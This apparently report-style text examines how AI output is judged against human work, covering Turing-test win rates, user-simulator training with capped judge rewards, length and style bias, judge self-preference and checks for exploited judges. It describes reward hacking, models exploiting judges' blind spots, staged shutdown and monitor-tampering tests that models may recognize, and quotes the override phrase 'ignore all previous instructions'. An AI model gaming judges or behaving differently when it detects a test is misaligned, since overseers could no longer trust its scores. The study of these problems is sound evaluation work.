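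AI text can pass as human and still be rated less helpful. *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* describes a test of messages for people trying to lose weight. Participants judged half of the AI messages to be human-written, compared with 62.5 percent of the human messages, so the AI did not pass completely. They also rated the human messages slightly more helpful.

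In Porter and Machery's poetry experiments, readers mistook the AI poems for human ones and liked them more. The AI poems' simplicity could explain both results. Readers could enjoy an AI poem because it was easy to follow, and might mistake a difficult poem by T. S. Eliot for machine-made nonsense. Davis thinks it may be reasonable to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem, but considers the human poems far better as literature. If Davis is right, readers reported their taste honestly but misjudged the authorship, and neither judgment shows which poems were better.

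### Whether a machine only has to match a person

If passing the Turing test means that interrogators can't reliably pick out the human, a model that wins 73 percent of its contests passes easily. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that such a score might mean the model is distinguishable from people, but point out that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed, one might win more often because of personality or writing style. On this view, a machine can seem more human than most people, just as it can write better code than they do.

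A good defense of calling the result a pass is that a real person could get the same score. If interrogators always chose the witness who seemed more human, and everyone had a fixed rank on that scale, a person who ranked above 73 percent of others would win 73 percent of contests. The formula would then put the same minimum distance of 0.23 between that person's conversations and those of a randomly chosen person. The distance therefore shows that GPT-4.5 did not behave like a random member of the group it competed against, but it doesn't show that its behavior was outside the human range.

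Whether a model needs to pass as one person or reproduce the variety of many depends on its purpose. A scammer's chatbot only has to pass for one plausible stranger. A researcher who wants to replace 100 survey respondents needs the variety of 100 people, so 100 copies of the same introverted 19-year-old would be a poor substitute, however convincing each was. Developers who use models to simulate users face the same problem.

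Interrogators who were guessing could produce a score of exactly 50 percent, but they would be less likely to produce one well above it. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators could spot a weak imitation. GPT-4.5's high score shows that they noticed something about that model too, but drew the wrong conclusion. Above 50 percent, however, a higher score does not mean a closer match to people. By these verdicts, a model that wins 73 percent of the time is further from the typical human witness than one that wins 56 percent.

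Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can make a model fail but can't explain its success, because the model has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. The experiment with self-descriptions casts doubt on this, since selecting texts for features that readers associated with humans was enough to put AI profiles ahead of human ones. The persona prompt also doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without any change to the underlying model. Some competence was still necessary, since a model that can't follow a conversation will struggle to pass for a person even if it uses slang.

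Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Testers could check this by giving the human witnesses the same instructions. If judges then chose the model and the person equally often, the persona would account for most of the model's advantage.

Better interrogators might also reduce that advantage. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common way to get a language model to abandon its assigned role. Few tried either tactic, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether the tactics worked or whether more skillful interrogators chose them. If the tactics work, teaching them to interrogators would lower the same model's win rate.

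## Aiming for indistinguishability instead of a higher score

If a score above parity can come from exploiting the judge, a developer could stop rewarding the model once the judge can no longer tell its output from a person's, aiming for a win rate of 50 percent instead of the highest possible. This target suits user simulators especially well, because a simulated customer or student is useful only if it behaves like a real one.

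### A reward with a ceiling

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built this idea into a training method called Turing-RL. The model has to write a particular person's next message based on some of that person's past conversations, a short description of their habits written by another model, and the conversation so far. The data came from 1,288 people who had chatted with AI assistants and 1,282 Reddit users.

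Some earlier methods rewarded a simulator for matching what the person actually wrote. But the same person could reply in many ways, and a simulator that guesses the wrong content may still sound just like them. Wang and colleagues therefore used a judge, a large version of the Chinese model Qwen3.5. It sees the real reply and the model's reply in random order and rates from 1 to 7 which one the real user wrote. The reward is

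reward = (min(score, 5) − 1) / 6.

| Score | Judge's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The real user's reply is definitely the human one | 0 |
| 2 | Very likely the real user's | 0.17 |
| 3 | More likely the real user's | 0.33 |
| 4 | Cannot tell | 0.50 |
| 5 | More likely the model's | 0.67 |
| 6 | Very likely the model's | 0.67 |
| 7 | Definitely the model's | 0.67 |

Without the cap, a score of 7 would earn a reward of 1. Wang and colleagues added the cap because they don't want a simulator whose replies seem much "more human" than real ones. They regard such replies as a possible sign of reward hacking, their term for exploiting the reward. They had this problem in preliminary experiments.

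The cap also discourages uneven work. If half of a model's replies score 7 and the other half score 1, its average reward without the cap is 0.50, the same as for a model that always leaves the judge undecided. With the cap, the average falls to 0.33, so the model gains more from improving its worst replies than its best ones.

The top score is one step too high, though, for a method that aims at indistinguishability. A score of 4 means the judge can't tell the difference, yet a 5 earns a third more reward. A lead of a quarter of a point is enough to get a 5. The judge gives each reply up to three points for how well it responds to the conversation, fits the user's likely goal and matches their style, then subtracts penalties for faults such as chatbot-like phrasing.

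Lowering the cap to 4 would remove the reward for winning, but it would not make replying like a human the best strategy. A second genuine reply from the same user would sometimes look more typical than the first and sometimes less. If such replies had scores spread evenly from 2 to 6, they would earn 0.40 on average under the lower cap, while a model that always scored 4 would earn 0.50. A reward that peaked at 4 and fell on both sides would penalize genuine replies that were unmistakably in character. With any fixed judge, a model maximizes its average reward by always giving the reply that earns the most reward, even though real people's replies vary.

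Turing-RL also trains the model to imitate real replies first, then uses a small penalty to discourage it from straying far from that starting point. In the chat data, the model also loses reward for a reply less than 0.6 times or more than 1.4 times as long as the real one, which limits what it can gain if the judge favors a certain length.

### What human judges chose

Wang and colleagues recruited 360 people to test three simulators based on the same 8-billion-parameter model. Participants read a user's history and picked which of two replies that user had written. Each figure in the table comes from 600 verdicts and has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points.

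| Training | Model's win rate, chat | Model's win rate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

Wang and colleagues treat a higher win rate as better, so they count the 57 percent on chat as a success. By the standard of indistinguishability, it slightly overshoots, despite the cap. The margin of error runs from 52 to 62 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the overshoot. The two simulators trained without the Turing reward were closer to 50 percent. On Reddit, the Turing reward raised the win rate from 41 to 50 percent, an improvement by either standard, but the reward for similar content did about as well.

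However, the imitation-only chat simulator was probably not a better copy of the users. Wang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge replies for 50 users in each setting, and it generally identified the real reply more often than a majority vote of the human judges did. The two were about equally accurate only for Turing-RL on chat. The human judges seem to have missed differences that a better judge could see, so a win rate near 50 percent may mean only that they were guessing.

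Turing-RL may have overshot on chat because its replies fit the conversation too well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them as more specific to the context and the user than the real users' own replies. In one published example, the real user abruptly changed the subject, while every model's reply followed on from the assistant's last answer. A human judge might well mistake the abrupt change for a machine's error. Wang and colleagues told the training judge to accept plausible changes of subject, but it may not always have done so.

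The training judge's instructions also list typical signs of AI writing, such as too many dashes, several emojis in a short reply and the phrase "You're absolutely right". A model can learn to avoid these signs without becoming more like the user. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots, and offer the human test as partial reassurance.

### Distance from 50 percent

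To measure indistinguishability, testers have to count errors in both directions. Dou and colleagues, whose SimulatorArena benchmark treats 50 percent accuracy as ideal, score a simulator by how far the judge's accuracy *a* is from that figure. Later work calls this the Turing distance:

Turing distance = |*a* − 50|.

A distance of 0 means the judge did no better or worse than guessing, and 50 means it was always right or always wrong. The distance divided by 100 equals the minimum total variation distance derived earlier for Turing tests.

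With GPT-4o as the judge, the best simulators reached a distance of 5.1 for math tutoring and 6.8 for writing documents. In the document task, many simulators had been recognizable by the length of their messages. One that reasoned before it wrote averaged 124 words per message, compared with 33 for people. Giving it a target length cut its distance from 38.0 to 10.6, but the same change made almost no difference in tutoring.

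A simulator that is harder to detect isn't necessarily more useful. Dou and colleagues wanted simulators that lead to the same ratings of AI assistants as real users do. The tutoring simulator that was hardest to detect, with the lowest distance, led to ratings that correlated with people's at 0.63. Another simulator was easier to detect, with a distance of 14.5, but its correlation was 0.77.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator of the same name on human conversations and rewarded it for realistic but difficult behavior, such as adding requirements late or refusing to answer a clarifying question. On this benchmark, the version with 9 billion parameters had a distance of 38.7, the best of the models they compared. Claude Opus 5 scored 42.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 48.7.

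Phan and colleagues concede that 38.7 is still far from chance. It means the judge was either right 88.7 percent of the time or wrong 88.7 percent of the time. The first seems much more likely, but the distance alone can't show which. A developer who wants to improve the simulator needs to know, because something is giving the simulator away if the judge is usually right, whereas the simulator is overdoing whatever the judge associates with people if the judge is usually wrong. Publishing the accuracy itself would avoid the ambiguity.

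Dou and colleagues reported much lower distances in 2025, although they used older models as simulators. Claude Opus 5 is unlikely to imitate people so much worse than GPT-4o did. The judge or the test conditions probably account for much of the difference, so a distance means little unless the reader knows both.

### Whether simulated users are as difficult as real ones

Testers can also check a user simulator without asking anyone to judge which users seem human. They have the same AI agent serve real and simulated users, then compare how often it succeeds with each group.

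τ-bench is a test of customer service in which an agent handles retail orders and flight bookings. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome and its messages contain all the information the task requires. Software checks both conditions, so no judge's taste affects the score.

Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 63.6 percent of real users, but 82.4 to 84.4 percent of the time when frontier models played the users. With two small models that had no special training as users, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users. A benchmark that used both kinds of simulator equally would give a success rate of about 66 percent, close to the rate with real users, even though neither kind came close on its own.

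*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) looked at why simulated users make the agent's job easier. It compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, while people were more likely to push back. Such simulators raise an agent's score without making the agent better.

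Simulators also gave more favorable ratings than people did. GPT-5.1, for example, overestimated how humanlike the assistant seemed by 55 percent of the rating scale. An agent tested only with simulated users could therefore benefit from both easier customers and more generous ratings.

The human figures may also misrepresent real customers, because Zhou and colleagues paid people to play assigned customer roles. These people may have been less persistent or careful than someone trying to change their own flight.

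Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall success rate, so both teams also grouped the tasks by difficulty. For each group, they took the absolute difference between the success rates with simulated and real users. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to groups with more tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones with real users, but on 70 and 60 percent with simulated users. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, both overall rates are 65 percent, but the average difference is 20 points.

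By this measure, MIMESIS was off by 6.9 points and GPT-5.5 by 18.8. The figure for different groups of human participants was 8.1, so MIMESIS reproduced the tasks' difficulty about as well as another group of people would. But its communication style on τ-bench was slightly less like people's than GPT-5.5's was, and the judge in SimulatorArena could still tell its conversations from real ones. A simulator can therefore be a good substitute for people in measuring task difficulty and still be easy to detect.

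Phan and colleagues also used MIMESIS to train agents. These agents scored 29.5 on average with nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. But all nine were AI models, so the result doesn't show that the agents would serve people better.

### Making safety tests look real

Safety researchers often stage a situation, such as an approaching shutdown, to see how a model reacts. If the model recognizes the test, its behavior may reveal little about what it would do in ordinary use. Kissane and colleagues therefore used the realism win rate, the share of comparisons in which an AI judge finds a transcript of a staged test more realistic than one of real use.

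Menon found that this measure is fragile. The experiment used ten staged transcripts, five about an approaching shutdown and five about tampering with a monitoring system, and ten real conversations from the public WildChat collection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each compared every staged transcript with every real conversation three times in each order, giving 300 comparisons per scenario per judge.

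| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in win rate when the staged transcript came second | 30–43 points | 7–9 points |
| Win rate averaged over both orders | 28–45% | 4.4–7% |
| Win rate predicted from separate ratings | 0% | 0% |

Both judges favored the transcript that came second. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one staged transcript read like "a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but that it reflected "a genuine research implementation" when it came second.

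Averaging over both orders removes this advantage, but win rates still varied widely between judges. A team that used only Sonnet 4.5 might have seen a win rate of 45 percent in one scenario and concluded that its tests were almost indistinguishable from real use. With Opus 4.5 judging the same staged transcripts, the win rate never exceeded 7 percent, so the higher figure reflects differences that Sonnet failed to detect.

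When the judges rated each transcript separately from 0 to 10, no staged transcript averaged higher than any real one, so the predicted win rate is zero. This prediction somewhat exaggerates the conflict between the two methods because it treats even a tiny difference in ratings as a certain loss, whereas an unsure judge would sometimes pick the staged transcript in a direct comparison.

It isn't clear which method better matches the problem safety researchers care about. A model under test sees one conversation, as in the separate ratings, but nobody tells it that the conversation might be synthetic. The experiment was also small, and the staged transcripts were generally longer than the real ones, which might have helped the judges. Menon recommends balancing the order and using the realism win rate alongside other measures.

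### Other ways to limit optimization

Turing-RL's cap is one of several ways to keep a model from chasing a judge's score too far. Another is to center the reward on a reference answer and flatten it above that point. The developer subtracts the reward model's score for the reference from its score for the new answer, then puts the difference through an S-shaped curve:

reward = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−difference</sup>).

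If a model's reward is the sigmoid of its score minus the reference's score, then for a standard reward model that reward is the predicted win rate against the reference. It rises from 0.50 at parity to 0.88 for a difference of 2, but only from 0.98 to 0.998 between differences of 4 and 6. The model therefore gains a lot by catching up with the reference and almost nothing by raising an already extreme score, where the reward model is least reliable. But the reward keeps rising past parity, so the model still has some incentive to outscore the reference.

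Some training procedures partly undo this flattening. Turing-RL generates four replies to the same message, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the four. With an S-shaped reward, four replies with very high scores would get slightly different rewards, and the division would magnify those differences. A hard cap avoids this because scores of 5, 6 and 7 all get exactly the same reward.

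In constrained training, the developer sets a target for one score and has the model maximize something else while meeting it. For example, a model writing the golf club's reservation procedure could try to include as many required steps as possible while keeping its preference score level with the human document's. Once the model reaches the target, training no longer pushes the preference score upward. But the target has to be low enough for the model to reach without exploiting the judge, or training will push the model to exploit it.

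Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different kind of limit in 2016. A *quantilizer* starts from a range of actions considered reasonably safe, such as the documents that professionals would write for an assignment. It ranks them by a score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, instead of always taking the highest. Every document in the top group becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the others are never chosen. For any kind of cost that can't be negative, this gives

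average cost with the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × average cost in the original range.

Suppose one in 1,000 professional documents contains a harmful error that the judge can't see. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth will choose such a document at most one time in 100, even if the judge gives every harmful document a top score. If it picks from the top thousandth instead (*q* = 0.001), the limit rises to 100 percent and offers no protection.

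By the formula given earlier, best-of-*n* sampling makes any particular answer at most *n* times as likely, so choosing the best of ten has the same worst-case limit as picking from the top tenth. In both cases, the limit applies to a single choice, so if a quantilizer makes two separate choices, each from the top tenth, a harmful combination can become 100 times as likely.

The quantilizer's guarantee holds even with a bad judge, but only if the starting range is safe. A developer would usually have to start from a model's imitation of professional work, which may contain errors that professionals don't make. Turing-RL's cap has no comparable guarantee. It limits how much reward a reply can earn, but a message no person would write still gets the full reward if the judge gives it a 5.

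### When parity is the wrong target

A model can easily reach 50 percent against a judge that misses most differences, so a developer who aims for parity needs the best judge available. The developer may also need to keep retraining the judge on the model's latest output, as with the reward models described earlier. Generative adversarial networks, an older method for producing images, work this way. One network makes images while a second keeps learning to tell them from real ones, so a trick that fools the second network may later stop working. Turing-RL, by contrast, uses the same judge throughout training.

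An average of 50 percent can also hide large errors that cancel out. For example, a judge might spot a simulator 90 percent of the time when it plays an overly polite customer, but only 10 percent of the time when it plays a rude one. If the two customers appear equally often, the judge is right half the time overall and the Turing distance is 0, even though the distance for each customer is 40. LLaMa's scores with the two groups of Turing test participants were a milder case. Testers can look for such errors by calculating the distance for each kind of user, task and judge before averaging.

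Errors can cancel within a single document too. On the quality-and-style scale used earlier, a model whose work is worse by 0.5 but whose style adds 0.5 to the judge's rating will win exactly half the time. Keeping its score at parity would limit how much the exploitation could add, but would not remove the exploitation.

When people want the best work they can get, aiming for parity also throws away real improvements. Suppose a model's legal briefs are better than a lawyer's in 80 percent of cases, and the judge always picks the better brief. The developer would have to make the model's briefs worse to bring the win rate down to 50 percent. A quantilizer gives up less, since it can aim for the top tenth of what people produce, but it still can't choose work that no person would have written.

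The loss is greatest when the human reference is weak. A model trained to be indistinguishable from the physicians who answered medical questions on Reddit would have learned to write short, hurried replies that leave out what the physicians left out.

Aiming for parity makes most sense when the goal is to resemble people, as with simulated users, survey respondents and realistic safety tests. Even then, success can cause harm. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained to write like a particular person could also impersonate them.

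For other work, a developer could apply the target to presentation alone. The golf-club model would get no extra reward for a document that looked more professional than the human's, but it would get full credit for including a step the human had forgotten. The judge would have to assess content without being swayed by presentation, which is hard even for people.

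## How to tell better work from an exploited judge

Testers can investigate why a model wins by changing one part of the evaluation, such as the judge, the available time or the documents, and measuring how the win rate changes. Better work and an exploited judge can both produce a score of 70 percent, but these changes usually affect the score differently in each case. Any of these checks can mislead, so testers should work out beforehand what result to expect under each explanation.

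### A second human

Testers can enter another professional's work in the same blind comparisons. This second human should win about half of the comparisons with the human reference if the reference is typical, and more than half if it is weak. Suppose the model wins 70 percent of its comparisons with the reference and the second human wins 60 percent. On the quality-and-style scale used earlier, the model leads the reference by 0.52 and the second human leads it by 0.25. The model should then beat the second human only about 61 percent of the time, so nearly half of its apparent lead came from the weak reference.

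The second human should score near parity whether the model does better work or exploits the judge, so this check alone can't tell the two apart. To separate them, a designer can also lay out the second human's text the way the model would. If that version wins nearly 70 percent of the time, layout explains most of the model's lead. If the score barely changes, the lead comes from something else.

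One extra person is an unreliable control, since three professional translators of the same articles once ranked first, fourth and tenth. Several people give a better estimate, but they may all share a handicap. If everyone worked to the same short deadline, the second human will score on par with the first even though both documents are worse than what professionals normally produce.

### A judge that played no part in training

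If a model learned to exploit one judge, its win rate should fall under a different judge, whereas a model that does better work should keep most of its win rate.

The score can also fall because the new judge is less accurate. Suppose the model's work is better in 80 percent of cases. A judge who is right 90 percent of the time will give it a win rate of 74 percent, and one who is right 70 percent of the time will give it 62 percent, even though neither judge is biased. To check for this, testers can have both judges also score the model as it was before training. If the new judge gives both versions lower scores, it is probably less accurate. If the trained version's score falls far more than the untrained version's, the model probably learned something that works mainly on the old judge.

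A steady win rate can mislead too, because two judges may have the same weakness. As the training experiments showed, a model that fools one AI judge often fools others. Human experts are better for this check, as long as they have enough time to find errors.

At a minimum, the judge should not be the model that wrote the work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight favored their own work. Differences in quality can't explain this, because the judges were ranking the same answers. Beliefs that a model holds both as writer and as judge might explain some of it. A model that is wrong about a drug's side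 effects will include the error in its answer and then miss it when judging.

### More time and better tools

Giving judges an hour instead of ten minutes, or letting them run the code and look up the sources, should reduce their errors. The model's win rate should then rise if its work is better, and fall if it had been exploiting the judges' haste. For example, if a model does better work in 80 percent of cases, raising the judges' accuracy from 80 to 95 percent would raise its win rate from 68 to 77 percent.

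The clearest sign of exploitation is a win rate that is above 50 percent with hurried judges but below it with careful ones. Random errors can't move a win rate from one side of 50 percent to the other. If hurried judges favor the model 70 percent of the time and careful ones 45 percent, the hurried judges' errors must have favored the model.

More time doesn't always make a judge more accurate. A judge may spend the extra time reading more of a persuasive document. In the reading experiment described earlier, the evaluators who approved wrong answers had used all the time they were given. Tools also direct a judge's attention to whatever the tools can check. A program that verifies quotations will catch a made-up quotation but not a genuine one taken out of context, so a model that relies on selective quotation could look better after the check.

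### Errors planted on purpose

Testers can also plant the same kinds of errors in the model's and the human's documents and count how many the judge catches in each set. If the model wins on merit, the judge should catch most of the errors, at about the same rate in both sets. If the judge catches 60 percent of the errors in the human's documents and 35 percent of those in the model's, something about the model's writing makes errors harder for the judge to catch.

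In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Training a model on such ratings would reward it more for fixing grammatical errors than for fixing factual ones.

The method also works on reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes another team's audit of a leading open reward model. The auditors rewrote answers to add one feature at a time without changing the length, then had the reward model and a strong AI judge score both versions. Ten of the 17 features raised the reward model's score but lowered the judge's, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

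A judge that catches every planted error may still miss the errors a model makes itself. When an editor plants an error by changing one number, the new number often contradicts the next paragraph, whereas a model that makes a mistake tends to build the rest of its argument around it. Planted errors therefore allow a reasonable comparison between human and model work, but they probably overstate how many real errors the judge catches.

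Planted flaws can also show when a judge's weakness affects its verdicts. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had OpenAI's o3 choose between two answers to reasoning questions. They made some answers repetitive by appending the question and answer three more times. When both answers were right or both were wrong, repetition in one cut its chance of winning from 65 to 29 percent. When exactly one answer was right, repetition made little or no difference. Tests that show judges the same content in two styles, like the formatting experiment described earlier, may therefore overstate how much style matters when the content differs.

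### Adjusting for length and style

When testers can't run new comparisons, they can try to remove the effect of style from the ones they have. The usual tool is logistic regression, which fits an equation to the verdicts. With length as the only style feature, the equation is

log(chance of winning / chance of losing) = strength gap + length weight × length gap.

The regression finds the strength gap and length weight that best fit the data. Setting the length gap to zero then gives the model's expected win rate if both documents were equally long.

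Suppose a model wins 70 percent of its comparisons overall, and its documents are often twice as long as the human's.

| Model's document | Share of comparisons | Win rate | Log of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length as the human's | 25% | 55% | 0.20 |
| Twice as long | 75% | 75% | 1.10 |

The strength gap is 0.20, and each doubling of length adds 0.90. At equal length, the model would win 55 percent of the time, so 15 of its 20 percentage points above parity are associated with length.

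*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies this idea to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Its equation also accounts for the difficulty of each request and limits the effect of extreme differences in length. The adjustment raised the scores of many commercial models, which often wrote shorter answers. The biggest drops in rank were among open models trained with human feedback, some of which may have exploited the judge's preference for long answers. The adjusted scores correlated at 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's ratings. This shows that the adjustment made AlpacaEval better at predicting people's votes, but those votes also favor long answers.

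Arena controls for style by adding an answer's length and its number of headers, bold phrases and lists to the Bradley–Terry model that produces its ratings. It estimates one weight for each feature across all models. When LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced the method in *Does style matter?* (2024), GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and several Claude models rose.

If the model's longer documents win because they include steps that the human left out, the adjustment subtracts real quality, as it did with the summaries described earlier, and 55 percent is too low. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with its control for positive tone, since positive answers may also be better. The regression also adjusts only for the features that the testers thought to include. A model that wins by inventing evidence would keep its lead, because none of Arena's four style features measures invention.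 Even with length controlled, a constant answer that had nothing to do with the requests reached an 86.5 percent win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### When one bias replaces another

Developers also try to remove biases from the reward used in training. They can start by choosing a better reward model. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models prefer a concise good answer to a wordy bad one. When a reward model did well on this test, models trained with it depended less on length for their win rates, although this comparison covered only four reward models.

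Another approach is to penalize length directly, but this can create a new problem. In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for each word or part of a word in its answers. They did four training runs at each of three penalty levels, including zero.

| | Before training | No penalty | Moderate penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
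| Average length (words and word parts) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Model's stated confidence in its answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers to factual questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The strong penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also got far more factual questions wrong while becoming slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty must have caused both. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have considered the change a success.

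Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They argue that hedging takes extra words and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so a length penalty pushes the model further toward sounding certain. They did not test this directly, and it explains the rise in confidence better than the drop in accuracy. The experiment also used only one reward model and one small language model. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, because the margin of error under the strong penalty runs from 29 to 52 percent correct.

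Lamparth and colleagues also tested a correction that subtracts from each answer's score the typical score for answers of that length. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04, which suggests that it had almost removed the bias. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to the same request. Among those answers, the average size of the correlation, ignoring its sign, rose slightly from 0.10 to 0.12. Three reward models that had scored longer answers higher now scored shorter ones higher. The corrected reward models were therefore still biased by length when choosing between answers to the same request, though often in the opposite direction.

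This can happen because answers to different requests vary in length for good reasons. Suppose a reward model gives essays higher scores than one-line replies, but an essay's length doesn't affect its score. Length and score will still be correlated across all requests, so the correction will subtract points from long answers. When the reward model then chooses among 64 essays, it will favor the short ones. Another correction, based on comparisons of long and short answers to the same request, reduced the bias in all five reward models in that test.

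The harm to quality was mostly small. Answers chosen with the first correction had win rates of 48.2 to 51.2 percent against those chosen without it, but the math accuracy of one reward model's choices fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction to a reward has worked. The same corrected reward can improve one model and push another toward a new bias, depending on what each model tends to write. Developers therefore have to examine what a model produces after optimization. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two starting models and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed had all the evidence needed to show that it removed a bias without creating another.

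### Reasons not to suspect every high score

Biased judges can still rank models accurately. In June 2026, Remeli and Hardt took five benchmarks with known answers and ranked 10 to 27 models on each. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so models had to write out their answers. An AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, then compared these answers in pairs without seeing the correct answer.

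On four benchmarks, the judge's ranking closely matched the ranking by accuracy, with only 6 to 9 percent of model pairs in the wrong order. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, 20 percent of pairs were in the wrong order, but the judge, gpt-oss-20b, could answer only 4.9 percent of those questions itself. When it marked each answer right or wrong instead of comparing answers, 38 percent of pairs were in the wrong order.

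In almost 58 percent of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so style could easily have distorted the ranking. But correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for related models changed the ranking very little. One reason is that weaker models more often repeated themselves after finishing an answer. The judge penalized this repetition, so even a superficial preference helped it identify the better model.

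The result applies to questions with definite answers and to models that had not trained against the judge. It also concerns rankings, which can be right even when every comparison with a human is wrong. Suppose three models differ from a human in quality by −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the judge gives each an extra 0.5 for style. Their win rates against the human are then 50, 69 and 84 percent instead of 31, 50 and 69. The models are still ranked correctly, but the worst one appears to be as good as the human.

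Many studies have found that AI judges choose their own answer even when another is better, but this isn't necessarily favoritism. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, and may choose its own by guessing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, January 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, it isn't favoring its own work.

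Only 51 percent of the earlier self-preference results remained statistically significant after this comparison. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer about a third of the time but chose other models' wrong answers even more often. Other models did favor their own answers. On general requests, for example, Gemma 2 9B preferred its own inferior answers 23 percentage points more often than it preferred other models' inferior answers.

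Ansari and colleagues' later results on medical questions also show that some judges have a real self-preference. They compared each judge with outside judges, while Roytburg and colleagues compared how one judge evaluated its own answers and other models' answers. A tester who suspects self-preference can run both comparisons before discarding a result.

### Outcomes that need no judge

Some work produces a result that testers can measure without asking anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs or a machine works after a repair. These results should be better than those of the human baseline if the work is better, but the same or worse if it won favorable verdicts by exploiting the judge.

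Forecasting is the clearest case, because events settle the score. On the forecasting website Metaculus, people and AI bots give probabilities for future events. When two forecasters answer the same yes-or-no question, the difference between them is

100 × log(first forecaster's probability / second forecaster's probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. Sounding confident doesn't help unless the forecaster is right. If events happen 70 percent of the time, a bot that always gives them a 95 percent chance will lose about 32 points per question to a rival who says 70 percent.

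In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, but the difference could have been chance. Metaculus had picked the bot team using questions that the professionals did not answer, so bots could not get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by only 0.26 points in summer. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time.

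The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, meaning they typically gave about 22 percent more probability to what happened. That gap closed without anyone having to find the bots' reasoning persuasive. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot in summer 2026.

Outcome scores can also mislead. Some bot makers found that they could raise their scores on questions with whole-number answers by putting no probability on fractions. People using the website's controls could not easily do this, so the bots gained points without knowing more about the future. Metaculus converted such questions to a format that removed this advantage. Outcomes in other fields are often slow, noisy or incomplete. A program can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain, and a skilled technician may finish a repair despite a mistake in the instructions.

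### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model to write repair guides for commercial refrigerators. It trained the reward model on the choices of technicians who had ten minutes to compare two guides and pick the one more likely to lead to a successful repair. In the final evaluation, other technicians work under the same conditions and choose the model's guide over one written by a colleague in 700 of 1,000 comparisons, with no ties. The company then runs more checks. All numbers are invented, and each win rate comes from 1,000 comparisons.

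| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| A second technician's guides against the same references | Second technician wins 51% |
| An AI judge from another company | Model wins 78% |
| Both guides in the same plain layout | Model wins 62% |
| Judges have an hour and the manufacturer's manual | Model wins 56% |
| Planted wrong settings that judges catch in ten minutes | 60% in human guides, 35% in the model's |
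| Repairs that succeed on the first visit, 1,000 with each kind of guide | 78% with the model's guides, 74% with human ones |

Chance can't explain the original score, because its margin of error is only about three points. The references aren't unusually weak either, since the second technician scored about even with them. The AI judge's 78 percent is little help, because that judge may be biased toward model-written prose.

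The plain layout cut the model's lead on the quality-and-style scale from 0.52 to 0.31, so layout accounts for roughly two-fifths of the lead. That part could still be a real advantage if a clear layout helps technicians make repairs. But the win rate fell even further, to 56 percent, when judges saw the original layout and had more time and the manual. If the ten-minute judges had made only random errors, more careful judging would have raised the win rate. The planted errors suggest that it fell because technicians in a hurry overlook more wrong settings in the model's guides than in those written by people.

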